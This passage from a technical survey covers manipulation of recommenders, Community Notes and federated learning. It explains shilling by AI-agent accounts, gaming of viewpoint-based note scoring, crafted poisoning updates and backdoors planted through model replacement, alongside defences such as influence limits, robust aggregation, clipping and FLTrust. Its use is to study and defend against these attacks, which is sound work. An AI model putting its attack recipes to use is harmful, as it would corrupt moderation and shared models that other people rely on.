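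Attackers can also adjust a campaign while it is running. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) use a coordinating program to direct a group of fake accounts run by AI agents. Some accounts test whether the service still accepts their ratings, some rate ordinary items to build up a normal history, and the least suspicious ones promote the target item. The program measures the overlap between its accounts, much as a detector would, and slows or pauses the campaign when the service starts to discard ratings or the target item stops rising. Nguyen and colleagues report that the attack promoted items better than earlier attacks and made representative detectors less effective. The attack needs no access to the recommender's parameters because it learns from the recommendations that the fake accounts receive.

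Detection has also improved. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) first screens accounts with behavioural checks that take little compute, then uses a language model to judge whether the titles and descriptions of an account's items make sense together. Li, Zhou and colleagues report that this worked against six kinds of attack and against kinds it had not seen. But the items in a fake account that copies a real person's history do make sense together, so this check would have little evidence beyond the target item.

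Robust factorisation does not require classifying accounts. It assumes that honest ratings follow a few shared patterns and that a small number of entries or whole rows may be arbitrary. It looks for simple patterns that explain most of the table and treats the rest as corruption. This suits random ratings better than the disguised profiles of Li and colleagues, which are designed to stay close to normal ratings. Li and colleagues criticise an earlier analysis of how well the alternating method withstands malicious data because it assumes that training finds the best possible solution, which rarely happens in practice. They suggest watching for changes in the correlations between ratings and combining models trained on different samples of the data.

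### Making raters earn their influence

Resnick and Sami's influence limiter, introduced in 2007, gives new accounts almost no influence and lets them earn more by improving predictions, without trying to identify attackers. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) summarises how it works. The system processes ratings in the order they arrive and records how far each one moves the prediction for a particular user. When that user later rates the item, the system checks whether the move made the prediction better or worse. An account's next rating can do no more harm than its total past improvement plus a small starting allowance, $c/n$. An attacker with $n$ fake accounts therefore cannot do more than $c$ of net damage, however few honest raters there are.

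In a simplified version, let predictions run from 0 to 1, measure damage as the increase in error, and set $c = 1$ and $n = 100$. A new account can then move a prediction by at most 0.01, for example from 0.50 to 0.51. If the user later gives the item a 1, the move has reduced the error by 0.01, so the account's allowance rises to 0.02. Another useful rating raises it to 0.04. An account that is right every time needs seven ratings before its allowance exceeds 1, the full range of predictions. With protection against a million fake accounts, it would need 20 ratings.

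This delay also applies to honest raters. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater grows with $\log(n/c)$, and that any method offering the same protection must lose about that much in the worst case. No useful system of this kind can therefore withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts. The loss would matter in practice because many people rate very little. In the early data of *Birdwatch*, the median rater had given eight ratings, and even the version for 100 fake accounts would restrict the first seven.

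A bound on total damage is also less reassuring for moderation than for film recommendations. An attacker can gain influence by rating harmless websites accurately, then use it all to promote one scam. The total error stays within the bound, but that doesn't help the scam's victims. Resnick and Sami explicitly accept this and limit net damage instead of protecting each item. They also leave open what happens when a rating causes harm later by changing how the system interprets other people's ratings.

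The limiter needs a later verdict to check each rating against. For a shared moderation filter, that verdict could be a trusted moderator's decision, and users would gain weight when moderators confirm their reports. Reports that nobody reviews would not increase a user's weight.

### Community Notes and agreement across viewpoints

On X, ratings directly decide whether a note appears under a post. An early version of Community Notes showed a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". Under that rule, an attacker with enough accounts can get any note shown. A note with ten ratings, half of them helpful, needs 22 more helpful ratings to appear, and it makes no difference who gives them.

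X now requires that enough contributors "from different points of view" find a note helpful. It enforces this with the rating model described earlier, which shows a note only if its helpfulness score $i_n$ is high enough. Let $e_u$ be the part of a rating that the general level $\mu$ and the rater's leniency $i_u$ leave unexplained. With the raters' numbers held fixed, the model chooses the note's $i_n$ and its viewpoint $f_n$ to minimise

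$$\sum_u \left[ (e_u - i_n - f_u f_n)^2 + 0.15\, i_n^2 + 0.03\, f_n^2 \right]$$

where the sum covers everyone who rated the note. Because of the heavier penalty on $i_n$, 22 extra votes from one camp mostly change $f_n$. The designers accepted that this would hide some good notes, because they considered it worse to show bad ones.

The rule also improved note selection. *Birdwatch* reports a survey experiment from December 2021 in which people who saw notes chosen by this kind of model were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. Republicans rated the model's choices about ten percentage points more helpful than the baseline's, and Democrats about three.

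An attacker now needs accounts that appear to disagree with each other. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) shows how to make them. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and the group tested the attack only in simulation. An account's viewpoint depends entirely on its past ratings, so the attacker picks a viewpoint for each account and rates old notes as a person with that viewpoint would. X publishes its code and, after 48 hours, its ratings. The researchers used them to train a small model that estimates a note's $i_n$ and $f_n$ from its text. They had 100 simulated accounts rate 100 notes each, which gave the accounts viewpoints ranging from −0.4 to 0.4. The accounts can then all give the target note the same rating, and the algorithm treats them as people from different sides who agree.

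The paper reports that fewer than ten ratings could lift up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes (those with $i_n$ below the median) over the threshold. That figure assumes accounts anywhere from −1 to 1, and it falls to 7.0% within the range that the simulated accounts reached. Fewer than ten ratings could not lift any of the notes already rated as clearly unhelpful. For vulnerable notes, the viewpoint rule mainly changes which accounts an attacker needs, and the attacker may need fewer of them than under the 84% rule.

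Selvam and colleagues also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. Suppose $\mu = 0.5$, $i_u = 0$, the penalties are the published ones, and four raters at $f_u = -0.5$ call a note helpful. Fitting the note's two numbers gives $i_n = 0.21$. If a fifth rater at $f_u = -1$ also calls it helpful, $i_n$ rises to 0.26. If that rater instead calls it unhelpful, $i_n$ rises to 0.51, above the 0.40 needed to show the note. Because support falls towards the extreme of one camp, the model predicts even more support from the other camp, although nobody from that camp has rated the note.

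X has other safeguards that would stop this note. One requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale. Accounts prepared as the researchers describe would satisfy it, but X also looks for groups of accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes, and it recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. These checks matter most when an attacker reuses accounts. Selvam and colleagues estimate that ten ratings on a single note would cost $30.50, nearly all of it for ten phone numbers at $3 a month.

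In response, X added a check that recalculates a note's score using only ratings it had requested from contributors. If the result differs too much from the score based on all ratings, the note doesn't appear. An attacker whose accounts each have a 1% chance of selection would need 100 times as many accounts, which would raise the cost to about $3,000 according to the cost model. The simulated attacks targeted only the core rating model, so they do not measure how well the complete system resists manipulation.

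Suppressing helpful notes on a large scale takes many more accounts. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran X's algorithm on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters. When about 12% of them consistently marked down helpful notes, the algorithm stopped publishing them. X's data from June 2025 include about 1.15 million raters, and 12% of those, or about 138,000 accounts, would cost $415,000 a month at $3 each. The number needed would be lower, because many of those raters rate too few notes to be counted.

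The algorithm filters out raters who match fewer than two thirds of its decisions on notes. It checks raters against decisions they helped to make, whereas the influence limiter makes them earn influence by matching what a particular user later thinks. When consistently bad raters made up less than about 12% of all raters, the filter caught most of them. Above that share, they had shifted the algorithm's decisions far enough to pass as accurate.

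Even when every simulated rater was honest, 30–40% of helpful notes went unpublished in the baseline, and over 80% did when raters differed widely in leniency. The share was 1.3% in a smaller test where everyone rated every note. This gap suggests that sparse ratings cause much of the problem, although the tests also differed in how much the notes varied. An auditor who finds good notes missing therefore cannot assume that someone suppressed them.

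A change in the kinds of notes that go unpublished is more informative. When about 20% of raters worked together against notes with one viewpoint, the algorithm published around 1% of those notes, down from around 20%, while other notes were largely unaffected. A coordinator could watch for such a one-sided drop. Truong and colleagues warn that the coordinator would need an independent way to sort notes by viewpoint, because the algorithm's own estimates can be inaccurate.

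## Poisoning through parameter updates

In federated learning, a hostile contributor can skip the training and make up the parameters it sends, which gives it finer control than false labels or ratings would. Suppose the coin-scam posts also contain the phrase "limited offer". Labelling them harmless lowers the weights of both phrases, so the filter may miss other posts it used to catch because of "limited offer", and someone might notice. A contributor that edits the update can lower one weight and leave the other alone. It can also choose a number of any size, such as the −0.9 that hid the scam when false labels could not. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) point out in *Manipulating the Byzantine* that poisoned data cannot produce arbitrary updates, so there may be no set of false examples with the same effect.

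Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, compared two attacks in simulations with 100 devices, 20 of them hostile. In one, the hostile devices trained normally on reversed labels, with 0 relabelled as 9, 1 as 8 and so on. In the other, they sent made-up parameters. The table gives the error rates of a neural network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, under three robust rules. Krum adopts the single set of parameters closest to its neighbours. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest, and the median takes the middle value.

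| Combining rule | No attack | False labels | False updates, attacker sees only its own devices | False updates, attacker sees all devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |

False labels sometimes did more damage. On images of tumour tissue, they raised the error rate under the trimmed mean from 17% to 37%. On a small set of breast cancer records, they raised the error rate under Krum from 3% to 14%, close to the 17% reached with false updates.

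### Reversed and inflated updates

The crudest untargeted attack sends the opposite of an honest update, multiplied until it outweighs the honest ones. Suppose all $n$ contributors would honestly send about the same update $u$, but $m$ of them send $-cu$ instead. Plain averaging then gives

$$\frac{(n-m)\,u - m\,c\,u}{n}$$

With one attacker among ten contributors, $c = 9$ makes the average update zero and training stops. A larger $c$ makes the model worse in every round. Under plain averaging, a single attacker can do this knowing only its own honest update.

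Shejwalkar and colleagues built a stronger version of the attack to test their claim that poisoning rarely works with a realistic share of hostile contributors. Their attacker trains the shared model to make more mistakes on correctly labelled data, then adjusts the length of the resulting update so that the combining rule accepts it. On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters and digits, the attack lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4% when 0.01% of contributors were hostile and updates were combined by plain averaging.

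A very long update is easy to spot. A coordinator who shrinks long updates or discards extreme values removes most of their effect, so other researchers looked for attacks that do not stand out.

### Small shifts within the normal spread

Honest updates differ from one another because contributors train on different examples. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, hide the attack in that variation. For each parameter $j$, the attacker calculates the mean $\mu_j$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ (a measure of spread) of the values that its own contributors would honestly send. All of them then send

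$$\mu_j + z\,\sigma_j$$

where $z$ is small enough that some honest values lie even further from the mean. The attacker doesn't need to see anyone else's update, because the method assumes that all contributors hold random samples of the same data. Its own contributors therefore show roughly what the others will send.

Baruch and colleagues give an example in which 24 of 50 contributors are hostile and the coordinator takes the median. If at least two honest values lie beyond the value the hostile contributors send, the hostile value becomes the median. Two in 50 is 4%, and in a normal distribution 4% of values lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so they set $z = 1.75$. They say this works with high probability, but only 26 contributors are honest, and the chance that at least two of their values lie beyond that point is about 28%. The mistake weakens the attack only slightly,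 because when fewer than two do, the median is still at or near the top of the honest values.

Measuring the distances between updates doesn't expose this attack, as a simplified example shows. Suppose each honest update misses the ideal one by a distance of 1, in a random direction. In a model with thousands of parameters, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so any two honest updates are about $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} = 1.41$ apart. A hostile update that misses by 1 in a harmful direction is also about 1.41 from each honest one. But honest errors largely cancel when averaged, while hostile errors that all point the same way add up. With 80 honest and 20 hostile contributors, the honest errors shift the plain average by about 0.09 and the hostile errors by 0.2.

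In the main test on CIFAR10, 20% of 51 contributors were hostile and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. Accuracy was 59.6% without an attack, and the attack caused a relative drop of 66% under Krum, 45% under a trimmed mean and 28% under plain averaging. Plain averaging did best because it diluted the shift. On MNIST, for example, 24% of contributors shifted their parameters by 1.5 standard deviations, but the average moved by only 0.36 standard deviations. A coordinator who adopts a robust rule to stop inflated updates can therefore become more exposed to small shifts. Baruch and colleagues suggest that an attacker who doesn't know the rule could have one contributor send an inflated update while the rest send small shifts.

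### Updates optimised against the combining rule

Fang and colleagues treat the attack as an optimisation problem. Let $w$ be the shared parameters that a round would produce without an attack and $w'$ the parameters it produces with one. The list $s$ has an entry for each parameter, which is 1 if the parameter would have risen in that round and −1 if it would have fallen. The attacker chooses its contributors' parameters to maximise

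$$s \cdot (w - w')$$

so it gains whenever a parameter ends up further back than honest training would have put it.

To defeat Krum, one hostile device sends $w_t - \lambda s$, where $w_t$ is the current shared model and $\lambda$ is the size of the step backwards. The attacker starts with a large $\lambda$ and halves it until a simulation of Krum selects these parameters. The other hostile devices send almost identical parameters, because Krum selects parameters that have close neighbours. Krum adopts a single contributor's parameters, so a successful attack determines the whole shared model for that round, which explains the error rate of 75%.

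An attacker can also corrupt the trimmed mean, but more slowly. Suppose nine honest servers propose raising a phrase's weight by 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and the coordinator drops the highest and lowest of the ten values it receives and averages the rest. If the tenth server is honest and sends 0.4, the result is 0.4. If it sends 0.1 instead, the coordinator drops the 0.1 and the 0.6 but keeps the 0.2, and the result is 0.375. The attacker has lowered the result even though the coordinator discarded its value. One such reduction is trivial, but the attacker can repeat it for every parameter in every round, and the neural networks in these experiments trained for 2,000 rounds.

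Fang and colleagues report that an attack designed for one rule also works against others, to varying degrees. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr disagree and say that these attacks have no noticeable impact when the attacker doesn't know the rule. They propose a more general recipe. The attacker averages the honest updates it knows to get $\bar{u}$, picks a harmful direction $p$, such as the exact opposite of $\bar{u}$, and sends

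$$\bar{u} + \gamma p$$

with the largest $\gamma$ that the rule will accept. It finds this number by trial on its own computer, lowering $\gamma$ until the simulated rule accepts the update and then raising it again in smaller steps.

An attacker who doesn't know the rule can use a substitute test. In the version called Min-Max, no honest update may be further from the hostile update $u_m$ than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

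$$\max_i \lVert u_m - u_i \rVert \le \max_{i,j} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert$$

A stricter version, Min-Sum, compares sums of squared distances, which keeps the hostile update closer to the honest ones. It usually does more harm under Krum.

These attacks did far more damage than the earlier ones. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr trained a network on CIFAR10 with 50 contributors, 20% of them hostile, and combined the updates with a trimmed mean. Accuracy without an attack was 67.7%. When the attackers saw only their own contributors' updates, accuracy fell by 12.9 points under the attack of Fang and colleagues, 19.4 under that of Baruch and colleagues, 38.7 under Min-Max and 45.0 under the version tailored to the trimmed mean. Showing the attackers all the honest updates raised the last figure only to 45.8. Keeping updates secret therefore gave little protection here, but in one test on FEMNIST under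 Krum it reduced the loss from 30.0 points to 2.9.

The direction matters as much as the size. On MNIST under Krum, one choice of $p$ lowered accuracy by 24.1 points and another raised it by 4.7. An attacker can choose $p$ beforehand by testing the attack on a small simulated federation built from the data of the contributors it controls.

### Attackers that do not communicate

In most of these attacks, the hostile contributors send the same or nearly the same update, so someone has to coordinate them in every round. *PoisonedFL* (2024) identifies a further weakness in earlier attacks. Attackers coordinated within each round but not across rounds, so their updates could push the model in different directions and partly cancel out. *PoisonedFL* keeps the attack consistent over many rounds, but it uses fake contributors under central control.

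*XFED*, published in April 2026, removes the need for communication. Malware on each device first computes an honest update $u$ from the device's own data, then adds a push in the opposite direction:

$$u - \mu\,\frac{u}{\lVert u \rVert}$$

Honest updates from different devices tend to point in similar directions, so reversed updates also tend to point in similar directions, even though the devices never communicate.

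Choosing the size of the push, $\mu$, is hard because the attacker can't see other updates and doesn't know the rule. Every contributor receives the shared model in each round, so *XFED* uses the changes between versions to estimate how large an acceptable update is. For each parameter, it takes the median of the past changes and adds four times their median distance from that median. The norm of the resulting vector is $\mu$.

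Suppose a filter has one weight, which changed by 0.10, 0.12, 0.08, 0.30 and 0.10 in the last five rounds. The median change is 0.10. The distances from it are 0, 0.02, 0.02, 0.20 and 0, with a median of 0.02, so $\mu$ is 0.10 + 4 × 0.02 = 0.18. The jump of 0.30 hardly affects the estimate. A device whose honest update is 0.10 sends 0.10 − 0.18 = −0.08, which is no larger in magnitude than the smallest recent change but has the opposite sign.

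When 20% of contributors were hostile, the attack in *XFED* lowered MNIST accuracy by 81 points from 95% under plain averaging, and by 15 points under a trimmed mean. Accuracy fell by 80 points under a defence that clips updates and then groups similar ones. The attack was effective against several defences even when only 5% of contributors were hostile. It did the least harm under FLTrust, which compares each update with one computed from trusted data, lowering MNIST accuracy by 7 points.

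The paper overstates its results when it says that this version beats all earlier attacks by a wide margin in almost all cases. On CIFAR10 under the median, for example, this version reduced accuracy by 26 points, while the attack of Fang and colleagues reduced it by 35 and *PoisonedFL* by 38. The clearer advance of this version is that the attacker needs to know less.

*XFED* also disputes the conclusion of Shejwalkar and colleagues that plain averaging is safe enough in real deployments. Its experiments don't settle this, because its simulation of 50,000 devices still makes 20% of them hostile, far above the shares on which Shejwalkar and colleagues based their conclusion. Malware that works without a control server would be cheaper to run and harder to detect, but it would still have to infect 200,000 phones to reach 20% of a million. By contrast, the operator of one server among ten already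 has its own data and the past versions of the filter, which are all this attack requires.

| Untargeted attack | What the attacker must know | Hostile share in the main tests | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for more errors (Shejwalkar and colleagues) | Shared model, some correctly labelled data, and the rule if it is robust | 0.01% to 1% | Small images, shopping records |
| Small shifts (Baruch and colleagues) | Honest updates of its own contributors | 20% to 24% | Small images only |
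| Optimised against a rule (Fang and colleagues) | The rule, and its own or all contributors' parameters | 20% | Three sets of small images, 569 medical records |
| Tailored, Min-Max and Min-Sum (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr) | Its own or all contributors' updates, and the rule for the tailored version | 20% | Small images, shopping records |
| *XFED* | Its own data and past shared models | 20% | Four sets of small images, shopping records, motion-sensor data |

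None of these tests used text, so they don't show how much accuracy a moderation filter would lose.

### Replacing the model to plant a backdoor

Breaking a spam filter attracts attention, so a spammer would rather have it fail only on their own messages. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed how one contributor can plant this kind of targeted failure, called a backdoor. Their attacker trains a copy of the shared model on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples. In one case, the resulting image classifier labels cars with a racing stripe as birds and handles other pictures normally. The trigger can be a feature that already occurs in the world, so nobody has to alter the picture.

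If the attacker simply submits this copy, averaging dilutes it. The remedy is to exaggerate the difference. Let $G_t$ be the current shared model, $L_i$ the model that contributor $i$ returns, $N$ the number of contributors in total and $\eta$ a step size that the coordinator sets. The next shared model is

$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_i (L_i - G_t)$$

where the sum covers the contributors in that round. If the honest differences are close to zero, the attacker can turn the shared model into its own model $X$ by sending the update

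$$\frac{N}{\eta}\,(X - G_t)$$

because the coordinator's multiplication by $\eta/N$ cancels the factor in front. When the coordinator takes the plain average of the models it receives, $N/\eta$ is the number of contributors in the round. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) explains when the assumption about honest updates holds. Once a model has almost finished learning, honest training barely changes it.

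If a coordinator averages updates from ten equally weighted contributors and nine send roughly 0, an attacker can shift a parameter by 5 by sending 50, since 50/10 = 5. The coordinator can reduce this shift by clipping updates, which means shrinking any update longer than a set limit to that limit while keeping its direction. With a limit of 2, the attacker's 50 becomes 2 and the average shifts by only 0.2.

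This protection fails if the attacker can inflate its weight in the average. When the coordinator weights contributors by their number of examples, the attacker has to multiply the shift it wants by the total number of examples divided by its own. If the tenth server falsely claims 2,700 posts and the other nine have 900 between them, this factor is 3,600/2,700, or 1.33, and an update of 6.7 produces a shift of 5. Clipping that update to 2 still leaves a shift of 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. A coordinator who clips updates therefore also has to cap the number of examples a contributor can claim.

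In experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, one attacker brought the shared model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task in a single round. They tested both image models and a word predictor trained on Reddit posts. With 80,000 participants, eight attackers who sent replacement updates reached 50% accuracy on the backdoor task, while 400 attackers were needed to reach the same accuracy by only poisoning their data. The eight attackers made up 0.01% of participants, which is within the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for poisoned updates.

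Exaggerating a malicious update doesn't always help the attacker as much. *Curse or Redemption?* (2021) multiplied backdoored models by 5 and by 10 and found that the backdoor worked only slightly more often, while general accuracy fell. It adds that a coordinator can detect such models as outliers.

An attacker who expects clipping can adapt to it. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes a version of the attack in which the attacker keeps its model so close to the shared one that even the multiplied update stays within the limit. The attacker trains for a while, moves the model back within the permitted distance, and repeats. In the ten-contributor example, a shift of 0.2 per round adds up to 5 after 25 rounds, if the attacker takes part in every round and the other contributors' updates don't reverse the shift. A server operator may well be able to take part in 25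 consecutive rounds, but the owner of one phone in a large service almost certainly can't.

The attacker can also train for inconspicuousness directly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues add a penalty for looking unusual to the quantity that training minimises, and Baruch and colleagues do something similar for their small shifts:

$$\alpha\,\ell_{\text{backdoor}} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\Delta}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{backdoor}}$ measures errors on the backdoor task, $\ell_{\Delta}$ grows as the parameters move away from the original ones, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Baruch and colleagues used a bright square in the corner of a picture as the trigger and made 24% of contributors hostile. On CIFAR10 the trigger worked on 95.1% of pictures under Krum, 80.7% under a trimmed mean and 7.3% under plain averaging. When they allowed larger shifts on MNIST, the trigger worked on all pictures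 under plain averaging too.

Some federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates, because single updates can expose private data. The coordinator then cannot inspect individual updates, so it cannot see that one contributor sent 50 or trace a bad update to its sender.

### Rare inputs and how long a backdoor lasts

Honest updates undo an attack faster when more contributors have relevant examples. Suppose ten servers' updates are averaged equally, and an attacker has lowered a phrase's weight. In each round, the update from any server with posts containing that phrase corrects a tenth of the remaining error. If all ten servers have such posts, the error falls by 10% per round and halves in seven rounds. If only one server has them, averaging reduces the correction to 1% per round, and halving the error takes 69 rounds. If no server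 has them, the error remains.

*Attack of the Tails* describes backdoors planted on inputs from the "tails" of the data, which honest contributors seldom see. To choose these inputs, the attacker can fit a statistical model to ordinary inputs, calculate how probable each candidate is, and discard the common ones. The attacker can then combine these examples with model replacement and a limit on how far the attacker's model may move. Against a spam filter, a scammer could use an obscure phrase or an unusual spelling that honest users almost never write, and put it in every message.

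Backdoors may be less durable in a neural network than in the example with separate weights. A neural network uses the same parameters to classify many different inputs, so training on unrelated posts can also erase a backdoor, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Bagdasaryan and colleagues criticise a rival attack because it trains on the backdoor examples in larger steps, so the shared model soon loses the backdoor and the attacker has to take part in every round. They recommend smaller steps than usual.

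They report that a backdoor planted in one round with that method survives for many rounds, and that an attacker who controls fewer than 1% of the participants can keep the model from unlearning it without lowering the model's general accuracy. They count an attack as successful even if the backdoor works for only one round, since a spammer can do a lot of damage before anyone notices.

Untargeted damage tends to fade faster when attackers are absent from many rounds. In one comparison by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr on CIFAR10, the tailored attack on the trimmed mean lowered accuracy by 45.8 points when all 50 contributors took part in every round, but by 14.0 when the coordinator picked ten per round. Errors on ordinary inputs are also the ones that honest contributors have the most examples to correct. Expelling the tenth server after a backdoor attack does not remove the backdoor from the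 shared model, and if the trigger is rare, the nine remaining servers may have no posts that would remove it.

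## Combining updates so that a few bad ones do less harm

A coordinator can keep much of this damage out of the shared model by replacing the plain average with a robust rule. Adjusting the weights in the average is not enough. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a single contributor with nonzero weight who knows the other updates can force any fixed weighted average to any value by sending an update that makes up the difference.

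Suppose ten servers each send a change to one parameter, and the coordinator gives the changes equal weight. Eight honest servers send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. Two attackers each send −10. The plain average of all ten changes is −1.2, so the parameter falls even though eight servers sent increases.

### The median and the trimmed mean

The simplest robust rules handle each parameter separately. Let $u_{ik}$ be the change that contributor $i$ proposes for parameter $k$. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean are

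$$g_k = \operatorname{median}(u_{1k}, \dots, u_{nk}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad g_k = \frac{1}{n-2b} \sum_{u \in U_k} u$$

where $n$ is the number of contributors and $U_k$ holds the values that remain after the coordinator drops the $b$ highest and the $b$ lowest. In the example, the two middle values are 0.9 and 1.0, so the median is 0.95. Trimming two values from each end leaves 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which also average 0.95.

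Both rules need little more than sorting, and *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) describes them as conceptually simple and fast. The median tolerates attackers as long as they make up less than half of the contributors, but the trimmed mean tolerates only up to $b$ attackers, so the coordinator has to guess how many there are. A cautiously high guess discards more honest values.

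If the attackers send 0.7 instead of −10, the plain average is 0.94, and the median and the trimmed mean are again 0.95. Both rules limit the bias but still fall 0.05 short of the honest average under either attack, and against the modest attack they are hardly better than plain averaging.

Even a limited bias can move a parameter in the wrong direction. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest contributors send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, the opposite sign from the honest average, even though the attackers are a minority. This can happen when the average honest update is small compared with the differences between honest updates, as it often is late in training.

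Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how small the error can get. Let $\alpha$ be the hostile share and $s$ the number of examples each contributor holds. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error of the trimmed mean shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{sn}}$$

and no rule can do better on a standard class of training problems with a single best solution. The median has an additional term of $1/s$. With ten servers, 100 posts each and a hostile share of 20%, the two terms are 0.02 and 0.032. With 1,000 servers, the second term shrinks to 0.003 but the first is still 0.02. More contributors therefore help against random error, but they help against attackers only if the hostile share falls. More labelled posts per server reduce both terms.

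These formulas assume that all contributors draw their examples from the same source, and they leave out the number of parameters, $d$. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), under weaker assumptions the error of both rules can grow with $\sqrt{\alpha d}$, while the error of more elaborate methods grows only with $\sqrt{\alpha}$. For a model with a million parameters, the difference is a factor of 1,000. An attacker who hides a small error in every parameter can produce a large error in the whole model.

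### Krum and the geometric median

Other rules treat an update as a point in space, with one dimension per parameter, and look for a point close to most of the others. Blanchard and colleagues explain why it fails to simply adopt the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Suppose one attacker sends −98 and the other sends −10, which makes the average of all ten updates −10. The update closest to the average always has the smallest sum, so the coordinator adopts −10.

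Krum avoids this by ignoring distant updates. If the coordinator expects $f$ attackers, each update gets the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2$$

where $N(i)$ contains its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, and the coordinator adopts the update with the lowest score. With ten servers and $f = 2$, each score covers six neighbours. When the attackers send −10, the score is 0.08 for an update of 1.0, 0.11 for 0.9 or 1.1, and about 596 for −10. Krum therefore returns 1.0, and it does so again when the attackers send 0.7.

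That perfect result is partly luck, because one honest update equalled the honest average. In a model with thousands of parameters, no single update will match the average exactly. Krum also discards the other nine servers' updates, whereas a variant called Multi-Krum selects several updates and averages them. Krum requires $2f + 2 < n$, so it tolerates at most three attackers among ten. It also compares every pair of updates, which takes roughly ten billion operations per round for 100 contributors and a million parameters.

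Krum's guarantee depends on how much honest updates vary. With ten contributors and two attackers, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires the typical error of an honest update to be less than a sixth of the true update's length. In the example it is about an eighth. But true updates shrink near the end of training while the random errors remain, so the condition eventually fails. In a test with ten contributors in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), Krum chose the hostile contributor's update in 26 of 40 rounds. The model made the errors the attacker wanted and still performed well otherwise.

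The geometric median is the point $z$ that minimises

$$\sum_{k} \alpha_k \lVert z - u_k \rVert$$

where $\alpha_k$ is contributor $k$'s weight. The distances are not squared, so an update pulls no harder from far away than from nearby. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, use this rule because it withstands arbitrary updates that carry less than half the total weight. If attackers hold a share $\theta$ of the weight, the result is no further from the honest average than

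$$\frac{2(1-\theta)}{1-2\theta}$$

times the distance of the furthest honest update. The factor is 2.7 at a 20% share, 6 at 40% and 51 at 49%, so protection weakens long before attackers reach half. The share is also a share of weight, not of contributors. A server that falsely claims enough posts to get 75% of the weight defeats the rule alone.

The coordinator approximates the geometric median in steps, because no simple formula gives it. It starts from an estimate $v$, gives each update a weight proportional to $\alpha_k / \lVert v - u_k \rVert$, and takes the weighted average as the next estimate. In the example with attackers at −10, the estimate starts at the plain average of −1.2 and moves to 0.35, 0.81 and 0.84. With a single parameter, any value from 0.9 to 1.0 minimises the sum, so three steps get close. The experiments in *FedSECA* (2024) also stop after three steps, and Pillutla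 and colleagues put the communication at three times that of plain averaging.

### Limiting length and checking direction

Norm clipping replaces each update $u$ with

$$u \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert u \rVert}\right)$$

before averaging, where $C$ is the longest update the coordinator accepts. With $C = 1.5$, each −10 becomes −1.5 and the average is 0.5. The parameter at least rises, but only half as far as it should. Clipping has no effect on attackers who send 0.7, so the result is then 0.94, the same as without clipping. The rule is cheap and has no fixed breaking point, because $m$ attackers can contribute at most $mC/n$ to the average. The limit is hard to choose, since a low one slows honest learning and a high one gives attackers more room.

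An update of normal length can still point in a harmful direction. To check for this, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the coordinator collect a small trusted dataset and compute its own update, $g_0$, in every round. Each contributor gets a trust score based on the angle between its update and the trusted one:

$$T_i = \max\left(0, \frac{u_i \cdot g_0}{\lVert u_i \rVert\,\lVert g_0 \rVert}\right)$$

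The coordinator then gives every update the length of $g_0$ and averages the results using the trust scores as weights:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_i T_i} \sum_i T_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert u_i \rVert}\,u_i$$

Suppose the trusted update raises the weight of "double your coins" by 0.3 and that of "guaranteed returns" by 0.4. An honest server sends (0.4, 0.3), which gets a trust score of 0.96. An attacker sends (−3, 4), which gets a score of 0.28 and is scaled down to (−0.3, 0.4). Averaging the two updates, weighted by their trust scores, gives (0.24, 0.32), so both weights rise. A plain average of the updates as sent would have been (−1.3, 2.15).

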